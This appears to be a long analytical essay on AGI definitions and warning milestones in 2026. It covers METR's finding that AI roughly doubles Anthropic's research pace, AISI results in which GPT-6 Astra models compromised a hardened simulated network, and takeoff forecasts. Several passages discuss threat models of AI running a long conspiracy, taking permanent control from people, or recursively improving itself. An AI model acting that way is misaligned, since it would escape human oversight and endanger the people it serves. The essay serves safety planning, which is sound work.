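The zeros for long-term memory storage stand out because the tasks sound so easy. An examiner might ask for the grocery list from a few days ago, or the name of someone the AI met yesterday. GPT-5 had a great deal of knowledge from training but could not add to it by working with people. (Retrieval is a separate ability, and both models lost points there for making things up.)

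*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but different examiners could give the same model different scores. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only these two models, so the best-known AGI score was a year out of date when Astra appeared.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect routine engineering to fill most of the gaps. They think memory storage needs a breakthrough, though one no bigger than the step to the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The date therefore depends heavily on memory storage, which nobody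 yet knew how to build.

### How a total can mislead

A system needs 100% to count as AGI on this scale. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most ten points, so the system must get full marks in all of them. The definition therefore requires every task, even though the score is an average.

If a trigger is set below 100%, however, a system can meet it despite a serious weakness. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90% and still forget each conversation. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn about this case and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Khoja's threshold of more than 95% prevents the most severe form of this problem, because a system would need over half the points for memory storage to reach it.

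The equal weights are also open to question. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to its total score, but a slow assistant that remembers the previous day would be more useful for most work than a fast one that doesn't.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for a severe weakness in another. His measure uses a family of averages:

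*M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)*

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how much weak scores matter. At p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores lower the result more, and as p approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score, which amounts to the every-ability rule. For two abilities scored 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 at p = 1, 50 at p = 0 (the geometric mean), 40 at p = −1, and 25 in the limit.

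For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58% with the ordinary average (his rounding differs slightly) and 16% with the geometric mean. His preferred measure, which averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, gives 24%. But the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he had to replace GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. His general point is sound, but the 16% depends so heavily on the number he chose that it is weak evidence about GPT-5's abilities.

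For a safety planner, Fourati's correction adjusts scores in the wrong direction, because it marks down lopsided systems, which can be dangerous. The ten abilities also leave out hacking and coding, because Hendrycks and his colleagues wanted to measure basic thinking rather than specialised skills. An AI could therefore become far better at breaking into computer networks without scoring higher.

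"A Definition of AGI" also defines several more specific kinds of AI. "Pandemic AI" can create viruses that could cause a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI" can do all the work of developing better AI without human help. According to the paper, these can arrive before or after AGI. A planner worried about one of them should therefore start from its definition rather than from the AGI score.

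### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic has its own broad milestone, "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Dario Amodei's description of it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, work alone for hours, days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

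AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge how close it is to meeting Amodei's definition. One of his examples is proving unsolved theorems, which AI was doing by the summer of 2026. Another is writing "extremely good novels", but in August Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. The phrase "most relevant fields" allows AI to be weak in some fields, but the part about remote work doesn't. Read literally, it requires AI to do everything a person can do through a computer, including planning a wedding, better than the best humans.

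Redwood Research turned the description into three things that people could check. Powerful AI should be able to:

- do all, or virtually all, of the work of AI research and development, at least as fast as humans would;
- do nearly all the scientific research that people could do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

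If AI obviously cannot do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Employees of AI companies could check the first ability fairly easily. Checking the other two would take longer, because an AI needs to learn the background to each job before anyone can tell whether it can do it, and because a company might not release its best model.

In autumn 2025, Redwood Research estimated about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. It would raise this to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI made research engineers about three times as fast and usually completed multi-week tasks inside AI companies. Taken at face value, the results of Anthropic's April staff survey meet the first condition, but they don't show whether AI met the second.

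The 6% partly reflects how much the definition requires. Redwood Research expects a "last mile" problem, in which AI can do almost everything in a field but still lacks a few scattered skills that are hard to train. AI can help close these gaps by speeding up AI research, but making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Even after AI has taken over all the engineering at AI companies, powerful AI could be another one to four years away. During that time, an AI might have dangerous research skills and still fail Amodei's test.

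Splitting the definition into three is therefore useful for planning as well as for settling a bet. A planner who fears runaway AI research, for example, can use the first item as a milestone and ignore the other two.

### When a missing ability holds danger back

There is still a good argument for broad definitions, because the abilities AI lacks may be what keeps it from being dangerous. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". A plot that lasts for months would involve unreliable suppliers, last-minute changes and many people who each know part of the plan. Organising a wedding involves the same difficulties, so an AI that can't do that may not be able to run a conspiracy either, even if it has proved many theorems.

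AI research may also depend on skills that a narrow list would leave out. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this already looked much too low. Yet she kept the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, because it would also take "research judgment" and "creativity", and AI still seemed worse than people at both. A planner who tracked only coding might have changed strategy too soon.

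A broad list of abilities is also harder to game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that when a definition fixes the abilities in advance, as Hendrycks's does, a company can't quietly drop the ones its model fails. A company that wants to announce success can train its model for a narrow test, and a planner who relies on such a test will be watching the wrong one if they misjudge which abilities a danger requires.

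But a missing ability protects people only if nothing can substitute for it. Agents can keep notes, search the web or pay a person to help. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They are probably right that feeding a model ever longer records of its past work is a poor replacement for memory over weeks or months. But it makes no difference to someone defending a computer network whether the attacker remembers the network's layout or has it written down.

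Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games also depended on a workaround, software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Anyone who had taken its lower score without that software as a sign of safety would have been wrong as soon as somebody changed the software, even if nobody retrained the model.

Gaps can also close between one model and the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Four months later Astra scored 62.7% even without the software that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, but Astra needed fewer on nearly every level. In June, a month after Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not far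 from a ten-year-old's time.

These are games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Long-term memory or judgement about people could take much longer. Still, a planner who believes that a model isn't dangerous in some way only because it lacks an ability has a reason to watch that ability directly. If a lack of memory prevents the year-long fraud, the trigger could be a model that earns five of the ten points for memory storage, whatever it scores on the other nine abilities.

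Some dangers do require AI that can do almost every task. AI that could run an economy without people would need a huge range of skills, and any short list would leave out something important. An all-tasks definition that includes physical work describes that danger reasonably well, but a planner would still need an earlier sign that it was coming.

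## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic in 2026

AI that speeds up work on its own successors would be one earlier sign. On 5 November 2026, METR, an outside group, published an assessment of how far this had gone at Anthropic. It found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding is useful for testing the definitions because it gives a date and a number for something close to Karnofsky's sixth tripwire, AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

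Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

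### What METR found

METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that the pace had doubled, but this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

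Outsiders could easily have missed the change because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise keeping its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that explanation untenable.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).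 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

METR gave staff surveys little weight. In October, some employees put the speed-up as high as 12x in informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, without much deliberation. In May, METR (2026) had criticised similar evidence in an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

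Readers can't check most of what persuaded METR, because Anthropic redacted it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. Those details bear on one of METR's most worrying findings, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

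### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She first separates two sources of improvement in AI models: more computing power for training, and algorithms that use that power better. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of an ordinary year in which each grows threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years, so doubling overall progress requires tripling algorithmic progress.

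The multiple is lower if algorithms normally contribute more than half of the progress. If they contribute two thirds, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2–3x, which also allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps only up to a point. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, in a standard formula from economics:

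*pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

With computing power at its ordinary level, four times the ordinary labour doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and nine times triples it. Progress at 2–3 times the ordinary pace therefore requires a labour speed-up of 4–9x.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company enlarges its research staff by 50% a year and needs all of that growth to keep its algorithms improving at a steady pace. AI then speeds up labour 6.25x, which makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. After six months, the company has made 15 months' worth of progress but has had only six months' worth of staff growth. Keeping the new pace now requires AI to speed up labour about 8.5x. Cotra's own rough estimate for Anthropic is 10x by November 2026.

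She compares the speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, since ten people get in each other's way. She thinks hiring could probably never have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The calculation rests on four main assumptions:

- METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason.
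- Algorithms contribute about half to two thirds of ordinary progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate.
- Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally.
- Finding new ideas gets harder in the way it did before AI helped.

The third assumption matters most within the formula. Economists would call labour's weight 0.5 when the two inputs matter equally. Changing the weight has a large effect, even before the third step:

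| Labour's weight | Labour speed-up needed to double algorithmic progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4x | 9x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 39x |

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters about as much. If algorithms contribute half of ordinary progress and the weights are equal, overall progress at 1.4 times the old pace requires a 3.2x labour speed-up, and progress at three times the old pace requires a 25x speed-up.

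The result surprised people because, under the same assumptions, doubling the speed of labour would speed up overall progress only 1.2x. That fits the 1.15–1.3x that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, and in August Kokotajlo still put coding uplift at only 2x. If Cotra is right, AI either became far more helpful within a few months or had been helping more than these estimates suggested.

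Cotra notes that her 10x figure is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak confirmation, because the 12x figure comes from informal polls that METR mostly set aside.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much AI speeds up its researchers, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If researchers spend half their time coding and can't do more of it without also doing more of everything else, AI could at most double their output, even if it made coding instant. If they write more than twice as much code, they may be making far more progress or testing more ideas that turn out to be useless.

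### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's policy includes a milestone that such a speed-up is meant to trigger. The milestone is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers found it unclear.

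The company's statements about this threshold changed quickly. The table draws on Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | private version of the report | best estimate just under 2x, but more than 2x is plausible |
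| 2 November | amended prospectus for its stock market listing | it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | second amendment to the prospectus | it has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

METR saw both versions of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97x, so it thought "roughly two" would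 have been more informative than "less than two".

Cotra went further on 6 November and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable but uncertain, because the threshold depends on Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without AI. If that was 20% above Anthropic's average for METR's comparison period, Anthropic would need 2.4 times the average to meet the threshold, which is more than METR's central estimate.

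Anthropic's determination four days later didn't settle whether Cotra was right, because it relied on what the company expected from future models. Counting expectations is sensible for a milestone that has to give early warning. Zinner points out that by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already over. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

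The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also seems to have announced the change only in the prospectus, since Zinner found no notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A safety organisation watching only those pages would have missed it.

The policy does not require Anthropic to pause at this threshold. The company plans to log all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole, but will not promise to follow them alone. Anthropic had launched the security projects by early April, long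 before the announcement. Starting early is a good idea when a response takes a long time to prepare, and the policy suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses might be sensible.

### Doubts about the cause and the size

The speed-up may have a cause other than AI doing research. After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of OpenAI's models on the Epoch index had begun rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models such as o1. Few people would credit coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025.

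So each company sped up once, about twofold, but at different times. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. METR's finding about computing power doesn't rule this out, because a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in computing power.

This is a strong objection to inferring AI's role from the benchmark trend alone, but METR also relied on other evidence, and it accepts that other factors contributed in late 2025. It claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued, though the evidence for this is largely redacted. Future results should help distinguish the explanations. Anthropic's scores should rise faster still if AI is driving the progress and keeps getting better at research, or continue at about the present rate if reasoning training explains the change.

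The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Anthropic's progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. OpenAI had already sped up for much of that period, while Anthropic had not. Anthropic's models may also be overfitted to the benchmarks, and the best models already get almost everything right on many of them.

Even an accurate doubling on benchmarks might not mean a doubling in everything AI can do. The index covers tasks with answers that a program or person can check, and AI does much better on these than on the vague, messy projects that Schwarz worried about. OpenAI's figures from the same summer don't resolve this, since they mainly measure how long agents run. The METR estimate is still the best outside measurement of the speed-up so far, and it led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

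### The AGI definitions in November 2026

By then, AI had clearly met only one of the general AGI definitions from forecasters and AI companies, DeepMind's Emerging level. Both Metaculus questions were still open, people disagreed about whether AI had reached DeepMind's Competent level, and nobody had shown that it met the definition in OpenAI's charter. An organisation waiting for any of the others to be clearly met before changing its safety strategy would still have been waiting while Anthropic's models improved at about twice their earlier pace, probably in large part because of AI.

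## Whether general AGI milestones come too late to act on

The organisation still waiting in November 2026 may have picked an unlucky definition, or it may have made a mistake that anyone who waits for general AI would make. The argument that it was a mistake runs as follows:

1. Useful responses take months or years.
2. Some serious dangers need less than general ability.
3. Companies use their strongest models internally first, so outsiders recognise a milestone only some time after AI has met it.
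4. Therefore, a general AGI milestone leaves too little time to respond.

The second premise is enough for a danger that comes before general AI, because no response can prevent something that has already happened. If the danger comes afterwards, the argument also needs the premise that AI moves quickly from general ability to superintelligence. A participant in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* states this explicitly, writing that if superintelligence follows human-level AI very soon, "it'll be too late at that point".

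### How long responses take

Actual responses have taken between a week and twelve years, and laws and training take years. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took five months to build its hardest hacking test.

| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra (2026) | about a week |
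| METR examines AI research at Anthropic and publishes its findings (2026) | 12 weeks |
| AISI builds its hardest hacking test (2026) | 5 months |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to law (2021–2024) | 39 months |
| A new researcher completes a doctorate | usually 4–6 years |
| Web browsers drop SHA-1, a security method with a known weakness (2005–2017) | 12 years |

The first premise clearly holds for laws and for training people. But past durations can overstate how long a response has to take. The switch away from SHA-1 took twelve years, even though better methods already existed when researchers found the weakness. Many website owners put off the change until browser makers forced it.

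AI may also speed up some responses. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyberattacks and cyberdefence within months. By September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The warning may not have caused this increase. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

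But a fix doesn't protect anyone until someone installs it. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon also warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. AI will probably shorten the technical part of a response more than the part that depends on persuading people.

### Hacking ability came first

AISI's Zero Energy test simulates a well-protected company network with no planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

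On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

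AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do under favourable conditions, and a member of the public might not be able to get the same result.

It still supports the second premise, because neither model had clearly met any of the general definitions above DeepMind's lowest level. The simulated break-in harmed nobody, but a week earlier the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in real attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed this largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such program was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

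The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, so the attacks that organisations suffered seem to have needed less skill than Zero Energy, and far less than general AI. Nobody has shown that these attacks caused the $10 billion of damage that Karnofsky looks for in a tripwire, so whether they were "serious" is still a matter of judgement.

It is less certain that AI could permanently take control from people without being general. In a discussion of Samotsvety's forecasts, one forecaster thought this was possible, so they didn't want to forecast when AGI would arrive and then whether it would cause a catastrophe. They suggested forecasting when people would lose power, or an earlier "point of no return". The point of no return is the better deadline for planners, because a response after it is useless even if the harm hasn't happened yet.

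### When outsiders find out

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model, and published the result only 18 days later. The lag was much longer for the older Astra. OpenAI had early evidence of its "critical" hacking ability on 7 August, and AISI confirmed it almost four months later.

In the meantime, the security company Irregular had assessed the older model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular used a different test, so its result doesn't contradict AISI's. But a planner who wanted outside confirmation before acting would have had a reason to keep waiting.

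The delay depends on which sources a planner trusts. OpenAI itself had disclosed the possible shift in hacking ability, so a planner who trusted the company could have acted much sooner. Governments may also find out before the public does. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the companies in the scenario deliberately involve the government, partly because they don't want it to discover later that they were hiding powerful models.

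For general milestones, the delay would probably be longer. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days because it had already spent five months building the test, and nobody has built one for "most cognitive tasks". AI 2027 assumes a lag between development and disclosure, since Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company will develop a superhuman coder "internally" rather than when it will disclose one. The third premise therefore seems sound, although the delay could be weeks for a government and many months for everyone else.

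### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

People may not act even on evidence everyone can see. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

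Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks people in this position are mainly afraid of looking foolish. Visible smoke is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody is embarrassed to leave the building.

He argues that no event short of AGI itself will have this effect. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can reply that the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right. Computers mastered chess, for instance, with methods that were of little use for anything else.

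Yudkowsky doesn't think experts' sense of how far away a technology is can replace an alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes. His more careful point is that a technology two years away can feel the same to an expert as one fifty years away.

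Events since 2017 mostly support him on AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and reports that AI reached them without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

Yudkowsky seems too pessimistic about narrower dangers. After AISI published its result, the NCSC told organisations to act in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Much of a fire alarm's function is to let people react without embarrassment, and an official warning like this lets a security manager ask for money without seeming hysterical.

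One commenter on the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, which milestone people choose may matter less than whether they have practised responding to it. A safety organisation can drill its own staff without convincing anyone else that the milestone matters, but a campaign for a pause has to convince others.

### From coding to superintelligence

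How much time a general milestone leaves also depends on the length of takeoff, the period between AI that automates AI research and AI far beyond human ability. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 and estimates what follows. It adds a "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better than the best human researcher, as a step between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and superintelligence.

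For each step, they first guessed how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work:

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up, from start to end of step | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, unless the first SC is already a SAR | 5x to 25x | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 2 months |

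Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after SC. That gap is longer than the sum of the median times for each step, because any one step could take far longer than its median. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. A general milestone such as TED-AI would presumably fall within the 13 months, leaving less time to act before superintelligence.

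The forecast depends heavily on the speed-ups, for which there was little evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's speed-up in three ways, got 417x, 26x and 24x, and chose 25x because the first figure felt too high. If every speed-up were half as large, each step would take twice as long, and superintelligence would come about 26 months after SC. The FutureSearch forecasters who contributed expected the middle step to take a year rather than four months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

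The group still does not expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI after seeing more evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. On those figures, someone who waited for TED-AI instead of acting at SAR could easily lose several months.

### An 18-month response

Metaculus forecasters expect a slower takeoff. *After a (weak) AGI is created* (casens, 2021) asks how many months will separate the first weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 32.6 in autumn 2025 and 28.1 in October 2026, when the middle half of the forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months.

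Suppose an organisation needs 18 months to respond. Its response arrives in time if the gap between the milestone and the danger exceeds the recognition delay plus those 18 months. The table applies this to the Metaculus figures:

| | Gap of 8.45 months | Gap of 28.1 months | Gap of 117 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised at once | 10 months late | 10 months early | 99 months early |
| Recognised after 3 months | 13 months late | 7 months early | 96 months early |
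| Recognised after 3 months, danger halfway to superintelligence | 17 months late | 7 months late | 38 months early |

Even if the milestone is recognized immediately, the response comes too late at the short end of the forecast and more than eight years early at the long end. The eighteen-month response time falls between the forecast's lower quartile and its median, so the chance of being too late is between 25% and 50%, perhaps about 40%. The last row is worse because many dangers don't require full superintelligence. If the danger comes halfway through the gap, even the median forecast leaves too little time.

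The starting point could also make the gap short even if takeoff were slow. If forecasters take "weak AGI" to mean the criteria of the weak AGI question, AI could get well on the way to superintelligence before anyone arranges the Turing test and the Atari game that those criteria require.

### If takeoff is slow

A planner who expects 117 months between general AI and anything far stronger can reasonably argue that a general AGI milestone would leave enough time to act. That gap is about three times as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act. A slow takeoff would also let people study general AI first and choose a response that suits it.

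But this reply covers only dangers that come after general AI, so it does not address the threat from hackers. It also requires the planner to know in advance that takeoff will be slow. If AI is advancing quickly, a planner who waits after the milestone to gauge its speed loses the months that matter most.

A similar problem arises with AI researcher Oren Etzioni's proposal to watch for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI is getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion of the proposal, points out that canaries are a reason to put off worrying only if there is ample time between their appearance and AGI.

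### False alarms

One remedy is to act on an earlier and narrower sign, though this risks false alarms. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 looked like a false alarm for months. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies said, but in September nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes. In early November, Martin reported that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

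A company that had dismissed the warning in September would have been wrong, even though the evidence at the time supported its decision. One that had spent the summer installing security fixes would have lost little even if the attacks had never come, because the fixes also stop ordinary hackers. Early triggers suit responses like this, which are useful whether or not the predicted threat appears.

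Acting early can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the danger is above 5%. At that threshold, nineteen in twenty alarms would be false. The calculation is different for a public call for a pause, where a false alarm also damages credibility.

An early trigger can also come too late. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated the hardened network seven months later, and the real gap was closer to four months if OpenAI's early evidence about the older Astra was right. An organisation that started an 18-month response in April 2026 would not be ready until October 2027.

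Estimates of such gaps can also shrink quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task AI could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut this to 4.7 months. Over an 18-month response, tasks would get almost 5 times as long at the first rate and 14 times as long at the second. So the lateness argument also applies to narrow triggers, which have to come early unless the response is quick.

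### What becomes possible only afterwards

Some responses can't start early because nobody with the power to start them would agree to it. A government is unlikely to halt an industry over a forecast, but it might once AI can visibly do almost any job. A planner who wants a binding pause could therefore reasonably argue that only a late trigger will work.

*AI 2027* assumes something similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the US government in the scenario "wakes up in early 2027", which is about when the superhuman coder arrives and leaves little time to act. Even in the ending where the leading company slows down, its lead over China gives it only a few months to make its AI safe. The scenario is fiction, but its writers wanted a slowdown, and Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write an ending with a longer one but couldn't make the politics realistic.

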